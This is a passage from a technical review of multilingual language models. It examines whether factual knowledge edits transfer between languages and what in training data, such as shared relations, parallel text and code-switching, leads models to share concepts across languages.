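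### Earlier results on edit transfer

Two years earlier, *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* used edit transfer to measure shared storage. The researchers edited 500 known facts in each of 13 languages in several 7-billion-parameter models, and counted an edit as transferred only if the model wrote exactly the new answer in the other language. Edits transferred best between languages with the same script, at an average rate of 37.6% in Mistral 7B. Between languages with different scripts, the highest average was 8.4%, in BLOOM.

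An edit is unlikely to transfer to a language in which the model couldn't recall the original fact. In BLOOM, only 36% of the facts known in one language were also known in a language with a different script. If edits can transfer only for facts known in both languages, about 23% of the edits that could have transferred across scripts did. The corresponding figure for Mistral, between languages that share a script, is 69%. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but after accounting for which facts each model knows, edits still transfer much less often across scripts than within one.

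Script could affect how well an edit transfers because of how languages share facts, or because names like "Space Needle" keep their spelling. If the English and German names consist of the same tokens, they produce almost the same key, so an edit made using one name also applies to the other. Studies could separate the two explanations by testing only names that differ, such as "Poland" and "Polonia".

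The findings did not depend much on the editing method. Results from ROME, MEMIT and ordinary fine-tuning of the middle layers had a correlation of 0.87, so a quirk of ROME's formula is less likely to explain poor transfer. But all three methods use a prompt in one language, so any of them could produce an edit that works only in that language.

In *CLM-Bench* (January 2026), Hu, Zhou and Xiao argue that models store facts separately for each language. Earlier test sets consisted mostly of facts translated from English. For CLM-Bench, the researchers started with 1,010 facts written in Chinese, many about Chinese history and literature, and produced English versions. The table gives the accuracy on the new answers after 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with MEMIT and with PMET, a variant of MEMIT.

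| Method | Language of the edits | Accuracy in Chinese | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Chinese | 63.21% | 19.55% |
| MEMIT | English | 44.42% | 75.47% |
| MEMIT | Both | 63.21% | 72.73% |
| PMET | Chinese | 41.83% | 19.50% |
| PMET | English | 43.15% | 19.60% |
| PMET | Both | 43.18% | 19.94% |

Measured against the PMET scores, MEMIT edits hardly transferred between English and Chinese in either direction. PMET accuracy is about 42% in Chinese and 20% in English whatever the language of the edits, so PMET apparently changed almost nothing. These must be roughly the scores a model gets without a working edit, probably because the measure gives credit for single tokens of an answer. The higher baseline in Chinese would explain why English edits seem to reach Chinese much better than Chinese edits reach English.

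Hu and colleagues also compared the weight changes. The Chinese and English changes were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.027 to 0.042. When they edited in both languages at once, the combined change was close to the sum of the two separate changes, with a cosine similarity above 0.976. They concluded that the model stores the two languages' knowledge in separate subspaces.

The low similarity is less decisive than it looks. For a single fact, the change is the product of a correction and a weighted key, and the similarity of two such changes is also a product:

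cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = cos(r₁, r₂) × cos(C⁻¹k₁, C⁻¹k₂)

If the corrections have a similarity of 0.3 and the weighted keys 0.1, the product is 0.03. A value near zero can therefore come mainly from the keys, which represent the subject's name, even when the corrections are fairly similar. Hu and colleagues also based this analysis on layer 12, which they chose from the four edited layers because Chinese and English differed most there. Without a similar comparison between two English versions of the same facts, we don't know how much of the difference is due to language.

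Additivity also has limits. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested it on a larger scale in *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, with 700 facts in 12 languages. When they calculated MEMIT changes for each language separately and added them up, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0% in every language across the edited facts, paraphrases, simple inferences and unrelated questions, so the model was evidently broken. When the calculation for each language took the keys of all 12 into account, by replacing K Kᵀ in the formula with its sum over the languages, adding up the changes gave 59.62%, compared with 63.85% for editing one language at a time.

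If edits in different languages were independent, the plain sum should have worked. It may have failed because the keys overlap. If all 12 keys were identical, each change would apply the full correction, and the sum would apply it 12 times. The shared calculation prevents this because each language's change accounts for the others. The failure might also come from thousands of small disturbances between unrelated facts, which would explain why even unrelated questions went wrong. Either way, near-additivity for Chinese and English at one layer does not carry over to a dozen languages, several of which share a script and many names.

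*Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (Sun, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents LangEdit, a method designed to limit such interference. The researchers used it to edit facts in up to six languages, one batch after another. Before each batch, LangEdit restricts the change to directions that the keys of earlier edits do not use, so a Chinese edit does not change the output for earlier English keys. This improved editing accuracy by up to 2.2 percentage points over other methods, counting an edit as successful only if the new answer ranked first.

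LangEdit assumes that each language needs its own edit. If two languages had identical keys, the restriction would block the second edit, which would do no harm if the first edit had already changed the fact in both. The method is therefore a practical response to poor transfer between languages and offers little evidence about its cause.

### From a failed edit to a shared relation

Even if further controls confirmed that facts edited in English do not transfer to Chinese, the model could still use one capital-of operation for both languages and look up the capital in a separate store for each. The patching experiments of Fierro and colleagues are compatible with this, and Verma and colleagues cite those experiments when they say their own results do not rule out shared multilingual representations.

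The results may also depend on which layer is edited. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared causal tracing results with the success of edits at different layers. Once the choice of layer was taken into account, the tracing results explained at most another 3.2% of the variance in success. An edit can thus work well at a layer that plays little part in recalling the fact, by overriding what earlier layers supplied. In the studies of Llama models, Lee and colleagues and Sun and colleagues edited layers 4 to 8, Hu and colleagues edited layers 9 to 12, and Verma and colleagues' AlphaEdit results came from edits to layers 16 to 20. A late edit may override the English answer without changing a store shared between languages, and the model would then still use that store to answer the Chinese prompt.

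Successful transfer is more informative about relations than failed transfer. When an English edit changes the answer to a German question, the German words for the relation have led the model to retrieve an attribute that was stored using an English prompt. This is expected if the languages share an operator for the relation, even if the subject's name is spelled the same in both. But the attribute could also be so strong that the model gives it in answer to any question about the subject, so the test should also include a German question about another relation, whose answer should stay the same.

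A simple extension would show whether the name or the relation stops an edit from reaching Chinese. After making Stockholm the capital of Poland in English, a researcher could mix the languages within the prompt:

| Prompt | Language of the name | Language of the relation |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Poland is | English | English |
| The capital of 波兰 is | Chinese | English |
| Poland的首都是 | English | Chinese |
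| 波兰的首都是 | Chinese | Chinese |

If the edit works in the first and third prompts but fails in the other two, the Chinese name does not lead to the edited entry, but the Chinese relation can retrieve it. If the edit works in the first two prompts but fails in the others, the problem is either the relation or the output language. Accepting both "Stockholm" and 斯德哥尔摩 as answers would separate those two causes. If the model produced "Stockholm" in a Chinese sentence, the edit would have changed the fact, and only the switch to Chinese output would have failed.

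## What training must supply for languages to share concepts and relations

The tests so far examine models that are already trained. To predict which concepts and facts a model will share between languages, we also need to know what in the training text leads to sharing. Candidates include names that two languages spell alike, translated texts, texts that mix languages, and the fact that all languages describe the same world. Riemenschneider and Frank isolated the last of these by training small transformers on arithmetic in two artificial languages that have no tokens in common.

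### Arithmetic in two languages

Each model has a single layer, reads an operation, two numbers and an equals sign, and has to produce the answer. Each language has its own tokens for the numbers 0 to 112, so nothing in the input shows which tokens stand for the same number. The arithmetic is modulo 113, so counting returns to 0 after 112, and 112 + 2 = 1. The models trained on 30% of all pairs of numbers. For each set of operations, the researchers analysed 20 models that solved at least 98% of the remaining problems in both languages.

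A model could solve every addition in both languages and still mismatch the numbers. To see why, relabel the numbers of one language, replacing each number x by kx + δ before the equals sign and by kx + 2δ after it. With k = 2 and δ = 1, the equation 2 + 3 = 5 becomes 5 + 7 = 12, which is also true. This works for every equation, since

(ka + δ) + (kb + δ) = k(a + b) + 2δ

There are 112 possible values of k and 113 of δ, so 12,656 labellings are equally consistent with addition alone. A model could treat one language's 2 as the other's 5, send both through the same addition mechanism, and never make a mistake.

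Subtraction removes part of this ambiguity, because the offsets cancel:

(ka + δ) − (kb + δ) = k(a − b)

An answer x now becomes kx, so 0 stays 0 for every k, while all other answers can still change. Taking the maximum of two numbers removes the ambiguity. Since max(a, a) = a, each number needs the same label before and after the equals sign. The larger number must also stay larger, so the labels must keep the order from 0 to 112, and only the original labels do. Doubling, for example, turns 56 into 112 and 60 into 7, so max(56, 60) = 60 would become max(112, 7) = 7, which is false.

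The trained models largely followed these predictions. In the table, similarity is the cosine between the two languages' average vectors for the same answer. For the transfer test, the researchers trained a classifier in one language to recognise whether an answer is 0, or whether it is 1, then tested it in the other language. Guessing scores 50% on this test.

| Operations learned | Answers the task fixes | Similarity, answer 0 | Similarity, other answers | Transfer, "is it 0?" | Transfer, "is it 1?" |
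|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | None | 0.05 | 0.02 | 49.4% | 49.2% |
| Addition under two names | None | −0.08 | 0.00 | 49.0% | 54.5% |
| Subtraction | 0 | 0.91 | −0.02 | 85.2% | 48.8% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0 | 0.79 | 0.03 | 80.8% | 52.1% |
| Addition and maximum | All | 0.88 | 0.84 | 77.8% | 77.2% |

The similarity, averaged over all answers, was 0.015 with addition alone and 0.843 with addition and the maximum. Learning addition a second time under another name made almost no difference, so an extra task helps only if it adds a new constraint. For the transfer scores, the researchers fine-tuned the models together with the classifier. The pattern was the same when they trained only the classifier, so the match existed before fine-tuning.

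Even the models that learned only addition had nearly the same eight-dimensional answer subspace in both languages, with an overlap of 0.944, compared with about 0.21 for random subspaces. Removing one language's eight dimensions from the other language's vectors lowered accuracy by 98.9 percentage points. Removing the corresponding dimensions of a separately trained model lowered it by only 0.1 points.

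So two languages can depend on the same components without having matching concepts. In these models, switching components off would show that the languages share them, but moving a number from one language into the other would fail. Similarly, researchers used English prompts to find neurons in Llama 2 that also mattered in German, but this does not show that "Poland" and "Polen" have matching vectors. The two languages may not even share all the components involved here, since Riemenschneider and Frank did not establish that they use identical circuits.

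A task that fixes a number's identity also doesn't guarantee a usable match. In the models with the maximum, the vector for an answer in one language led to the right number token in the other only 12.5% of the time. That is well above chance (0.9%) but low for vectors with a similarity of 0.843. With subtraction alone, nine of the 20 models matched the number zero correctly in only one direction.

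### From numbers to countries

The relabelling argument also applies to facts. Suppose a model's Spanish text contained only statements about capitals. Swapping Poland with Sweden and Warsaw with Stockholm would leave every statement true, so the capital-of relation alone could not establish that "Polonia" is Poland. Adding statements about borders would help, because Poland borders Germany and Sweden does not, but adding statements about continents would not, because both countries are in Europe. A country that texts describe through many relations should therefore be easier to match across languages than one mentioned only with its capital.

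Riemenschneider and Frank similarly expect rare entities and languages with little text to align less reliably, because the text gives a model too little evidence of the relations. But their models show only that relations *can* align two languages without other help. In the toy world, both languages describe exactly the same problems and every number is equally common. English and Spanish texts cover different parts of the world in different detail, and they also contain shared names and translations. The toy experiments therefore don't measure how much of the alignment in a real model comes from relations.

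Models trained on only one real language offer some evidence, because they have no second language to align with. Zhou and colleagues used such models, with 125 million parameters each. As the patching experiment described earlier showed, a country's vector from the English model can work in the German one after a rotation. To find the rotation, the researchers put the English and German vectors of translated sentences into the rows of two matrices, X and Y, and solved

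minimise |XW − Y|², subject to WᵀW = I

The condition keeps all angles and lengths unchanged, so W can rotate the English vectors but not stretch them. Across 36 language pairs, the rotated vector of a new sentence was closest to the vector of its own translation 88.7% of the time. Without the rotation, this happened 0.2% of the time. A linear map that could also stretch the vectors brought them closer to their targets on average, but the correct translation was the closest only 81.4% of the time.

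The 85% success rate of the patching experiment is slightly flattering, because the researchers chose the layer at which patching starts separately for each language. With a fixed starting layer, and with the same rotation for other relations, the results were:

| Relation | Rotated English vector | German model's own vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 79.7% | 97.6% | 48.5% |
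| City's country | 74.7% | 96.2% | 43.3% |
| Country's continent | 53.3% | 87.9% | 5.3% |
| Landmark's city | 60.7% | 76.7% | 38.9% |
| Work's author | 47.0% | 54.5% | 17.4% |

All these figures include any rise in the probability of the intended answer, even if the model's top answer is still a different one. The gap between these figures and those for random vectors is still large for every relation in the table.

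These models are the reverse of the addition-only ones, because their concepts correspond but they share no machinery. Text in two languages evidently has enough common structure for separate models to arrange concepts in similar patterns. The patterns were more alike for languages with similar grammar (the correlation with grammatical distance was −0.64), and they became more alike as training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes per language. The models trained on more text were also larger, which may explain some of that increase.

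However, the researchers needed translated sentences to find the rotation. Nobody supplies a rotation inside a multilingual model, so something in training has to bring the languages onto the same axes.

### When one model keeps its languages apart

Models do not always share concepts and relations across languages, even when the correspondence is obvious. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with about two million parameters on invented facts about where and when people were born and died. The facts were written in two artificial languages that used the same names, cities and years but otherwise different words. Some facts appeared in both languages and others in only one. The researchers then asked the models about the single-language facts in the other language.

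All the models recalled more than 99% of facts in the language they had learned them in, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. The outcome depended on an early phase of training, when the vectors of models that later failed grouped by language. Sentences about different facts in the same language had more similar vectors than sentences about the same fact in different languages. A score comparing similarity across languages with similarity within one language correlated with final accuracy at over 0.95.

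Blum and colleagues attribute the separation to how useful the language is as a clue. Spanish texts mention Spanish cities more often than German texts do, so a model that has not yet learned who was born where can lower its error by guessing "Madrid" in any Spanish sentence. If it can also recognise the language easily, it learns this shortcut first, and the language then dominates its vectors.

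To test this, the researchers added the same new facts to a dataset in two ways. One version made each city and year equally common in both languages, while the other added the facts in the language where the city or year was already more common. Transfer was consistently worse in the unbalanced version. Balancing helped even when no fact appeared in both languages, so the improvement did not depend on parallel text. The researchers also report that models unify their languages more readily when the languages are harder to tell apart. One of their tests of this replaced whole-word tokens with single characters.

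This implies that one model can share some relations across languages and separate others. One of the models in this study transferred years perfectly but not cities. We should expect the least sharing for relations whose common answers differ most between languages, such as birthplaces, and more for relations such as a chemical element's atomic number.

### Translations and mixed text

A larger share of parallel text improved transfer in the experiments of Blum and colleagues, but it seems to matter less in more realistic training. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compares models trained on different proportions of parallel text and finds little lasting difference in alignment, though the parallel text may have helped during the first 20,000 steps. Natural corpora already describe many of the same things in several languages,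 so explicit translations may add little that a model could not learn without them.

Another source is code-switching, in which a text changes language midway. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026) found that training on such text made a model's representations of translated sentences in English, Dutch and Chinese more alike, and that the effect persisted when training continued on monolingual documents. Replacing words with foreign ones incoherently did not have this effect, so the mixed text has to make sense.

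*Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) distinguishes the effect of code-switching, or mixing two languages in the same text, from that of similar spelling. English and Dutch words that look alike, such as "material" and "materiaal", had similar vectors even without code-switching. Code-switched text brought pairs that look less alike, such as "answer" and "antwoord", closer together. For English and Chinese, the effect on whole sentences was weaker, and only some ways of mixing the text produced a slight gain.

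### How early a shared concept space forms

To see when sharing appears in a real model, Körner and colleagues repeated their concept patching on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM 1.7B, saved as it trained on four trillion tokens. From early on, the model translated about as well from a mean of other languages' vectors as from the word itself, or better. Comparisons at the first two checkpoints mean little, because both methods failed and many outputs were gibberish. But the researchers found no long stage in which the languages had separate concepts that later merged.

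The larger a language's share of the training data, the better the model could use the shared concepts in that language. Patching improved translation most into English (32.5% to 50% of the data), less into Chinese (3–4%) and least into Russian (2–3%). The model produced frequent words correctly early in training but almost never produced some rare ones correctly, as one would expect if it needs enough evidence about a concept to match it across languages.

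In the last tenth of training, translation improved noticeably for Russian, Polish, Finnish and Estonian. Körner and colleagues credit a change in the parallel text, most of which had paired other languages with English until then, but which linked several languages directly in this phase. The developers also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34% at the same time, so the improvement could have come from better text.

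How early a model develops a shared concept space depends on its training data. Apertus 8B already had a working concept space at its first available checkpoint, after 210 billion tokens. In OLMo-2 7B, whose training data included non-English text only by accident, patching results kept improving throughout training, and English vectors generally worked better than the mean of vectors from other languages.

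Shared concepts do not ensure consistent answers, though. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) tracks both during training. For languages with the same script, RankC, which measures how consistently a model ranks answers across languages, reached about 0.75 to 0.80 after two billion tokens and then hardly changed. For languages with different scripts, it rose by only 0.04 to 0.07. Accuracy and the alignment of the vectors continued to improve long after that, so a model can align its languages internally without ranking answers much more consistently.

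### English and Mandarin in different models

Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, compared how far English and Mandarin share concepts in finished models. They grouped token vectors from both languages into clusters, which they treated as concepts. For each sentence they then calculated the share p(c) of its tokens' membership that falls in each cluster c, and compared a sentence with its translation:

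shared mass = Σ min( p_en(c), p_zh(c) )

Sentences can share clusters for punctuation or common grammar, so the researchers subtracted the value for randomly paired sentences.

| Model | Translations | Random pairs | Average difference | Largest difference in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.140 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.024 | 0.098 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.245 | 0.196 | 0.049 | 0.119 |
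| Qwen3 8B | 0.244 | 0.201 | 0.043 | 0.101 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.039 | 0.082 |

Specht and colleagues conclude that sharing across languages depends on training. Model size probably doesn't explain Qwen's lead over Llama, since the smallest Qwen model shows the largest difference. But the three model families also differ in architecture and tokenizer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

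The researchers see the result as a counterpoint to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models trained on different data converge on similar representations of the world. GPT-2 is a poor test of that idea because its training text was predominantly English, which gave it little opportunity to form Mandarin concepts that could converge with the English ones. Zhou and colleagues found that the vectors of their Chinese model, which did learn from Chinese text, could be aligned with English ones. The two results are compatible if a model needs substantial text in both languages before it can share concepts between them.

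### Facts learned directly and facts carried over from English

If its concepts match across languages, a model could in principle learn a fact in English and recall it in Arabic. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens by testing checkpoints of OLMo 7B on 1,197 KLAR facts in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the documents in OLMo's public, mostly English training text that mention both the subject and the object.

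The model was much more likely to recall frequent facts. Across all languages, the probability of a right answer had a correlation of 0.93 with the logarithm of a fact's frequency. In English, accuracy reached about 80% after 50,000 of the 400,000 training steps and hardly rose after that. Merullo and colleagues had found a similar effect of frequency on linear maps in English.

Within a single language, frequency predicts recall less well than the correlation suggests. The researchers looked for the document count that best separated the facts OLMo recalled from those it did not. For Arabic, this threshold was 3,485 documents. It correctly classified 988 of the 1,197 facts, one more than always predicting failure would have. OLMo recalled 210 facts in Arabic, and 209 of them fell below the threshold.

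Liu and colleagues attribute most such successes to transfer from English. They found that when OLMo recalled a rare fact correctly, its vectors for the prompt were more similar to those for the English prompt than when it got an equally rare fact wrong. But this difference became clear only after about 50,000 training steps, while in Arabic, Greek and Korean OLMo already got more than 60% of these facts right after 20,000. The closer vectors may therefore partly result from successful recall. Many of the successes also involve continents and religions, which have few possible answers, so a model can often guess correctly without knowing the fact.

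Identical names help in a different way, because English text can teach a French fact directly if the tokens are the same, without any match between different words. In French, 341 of the answers are spelled as in English, and OLMo recalls such facts well in languages with the Latin script. But only 16 of the 134 surprising successes in French are of this kind, because a document that mentions "France" and "Paris" counts for both languages, so a fact with identical names rarely has a low count.

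A stronger test is to remove the fact from the second language. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, started with an English model of 572 million parameters and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. They prepared several versions of the Persian text for 500 facts:

- Without any sentence that contains both the subject and the object.
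- Without any sentence that mentions the subject at all.
- With neutral sentences in place of those that mention the subject, so that the model still learned the Persian name.
- With a similar amount of other text removed and all the facts left in, as a control.

Each model then chose between the right answer and four wrong ones. For a person's birthplace, the difficult wrong answers were other cities in the region the name suggests, so a model could not succeed just by linking a Persian name with Iran.

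When the Persian text never mentioned the subject, a large majority of the facts the model knew in English did not transfer. Removing only the sentences with both subject and object did not remove everything the model could learn about a fact from the Persian text. Transfer looked much more common when the wrong answers were chosen at random, which makes it more likely that some of OLMo's successes were informed guesses.

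Transfer also depended on how often English text mentions the subject. Facts about people and places from the Persian-speaking world, which are far rarer in the English text, hardly transferred, although the most frequently mentioned ones transferred moderately often. Oji and colleagues conclude that a strong representation in English is necessary but not sufficient for transfer. Their model learned English first and Persian afterwards, so it lacked the early bilingual phase that decided the outcome in Blum and colleagues' study. Training on both languages from the start might produce more transfer.

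This suggests choosing countries for a capital-of test by their counts in the training text. If Persian documents often name a country together with its capital, the model will probably answer correctly in Persian whether or not it shares anything between Persian and English. The test should use countries that English documents often name with their capitals but Persian documents mention only without them. The wrong options should include the country's largest city other than the capital, because a model that has only matched the country's name across the two languages could still pick out the capital from among cities on other continents.
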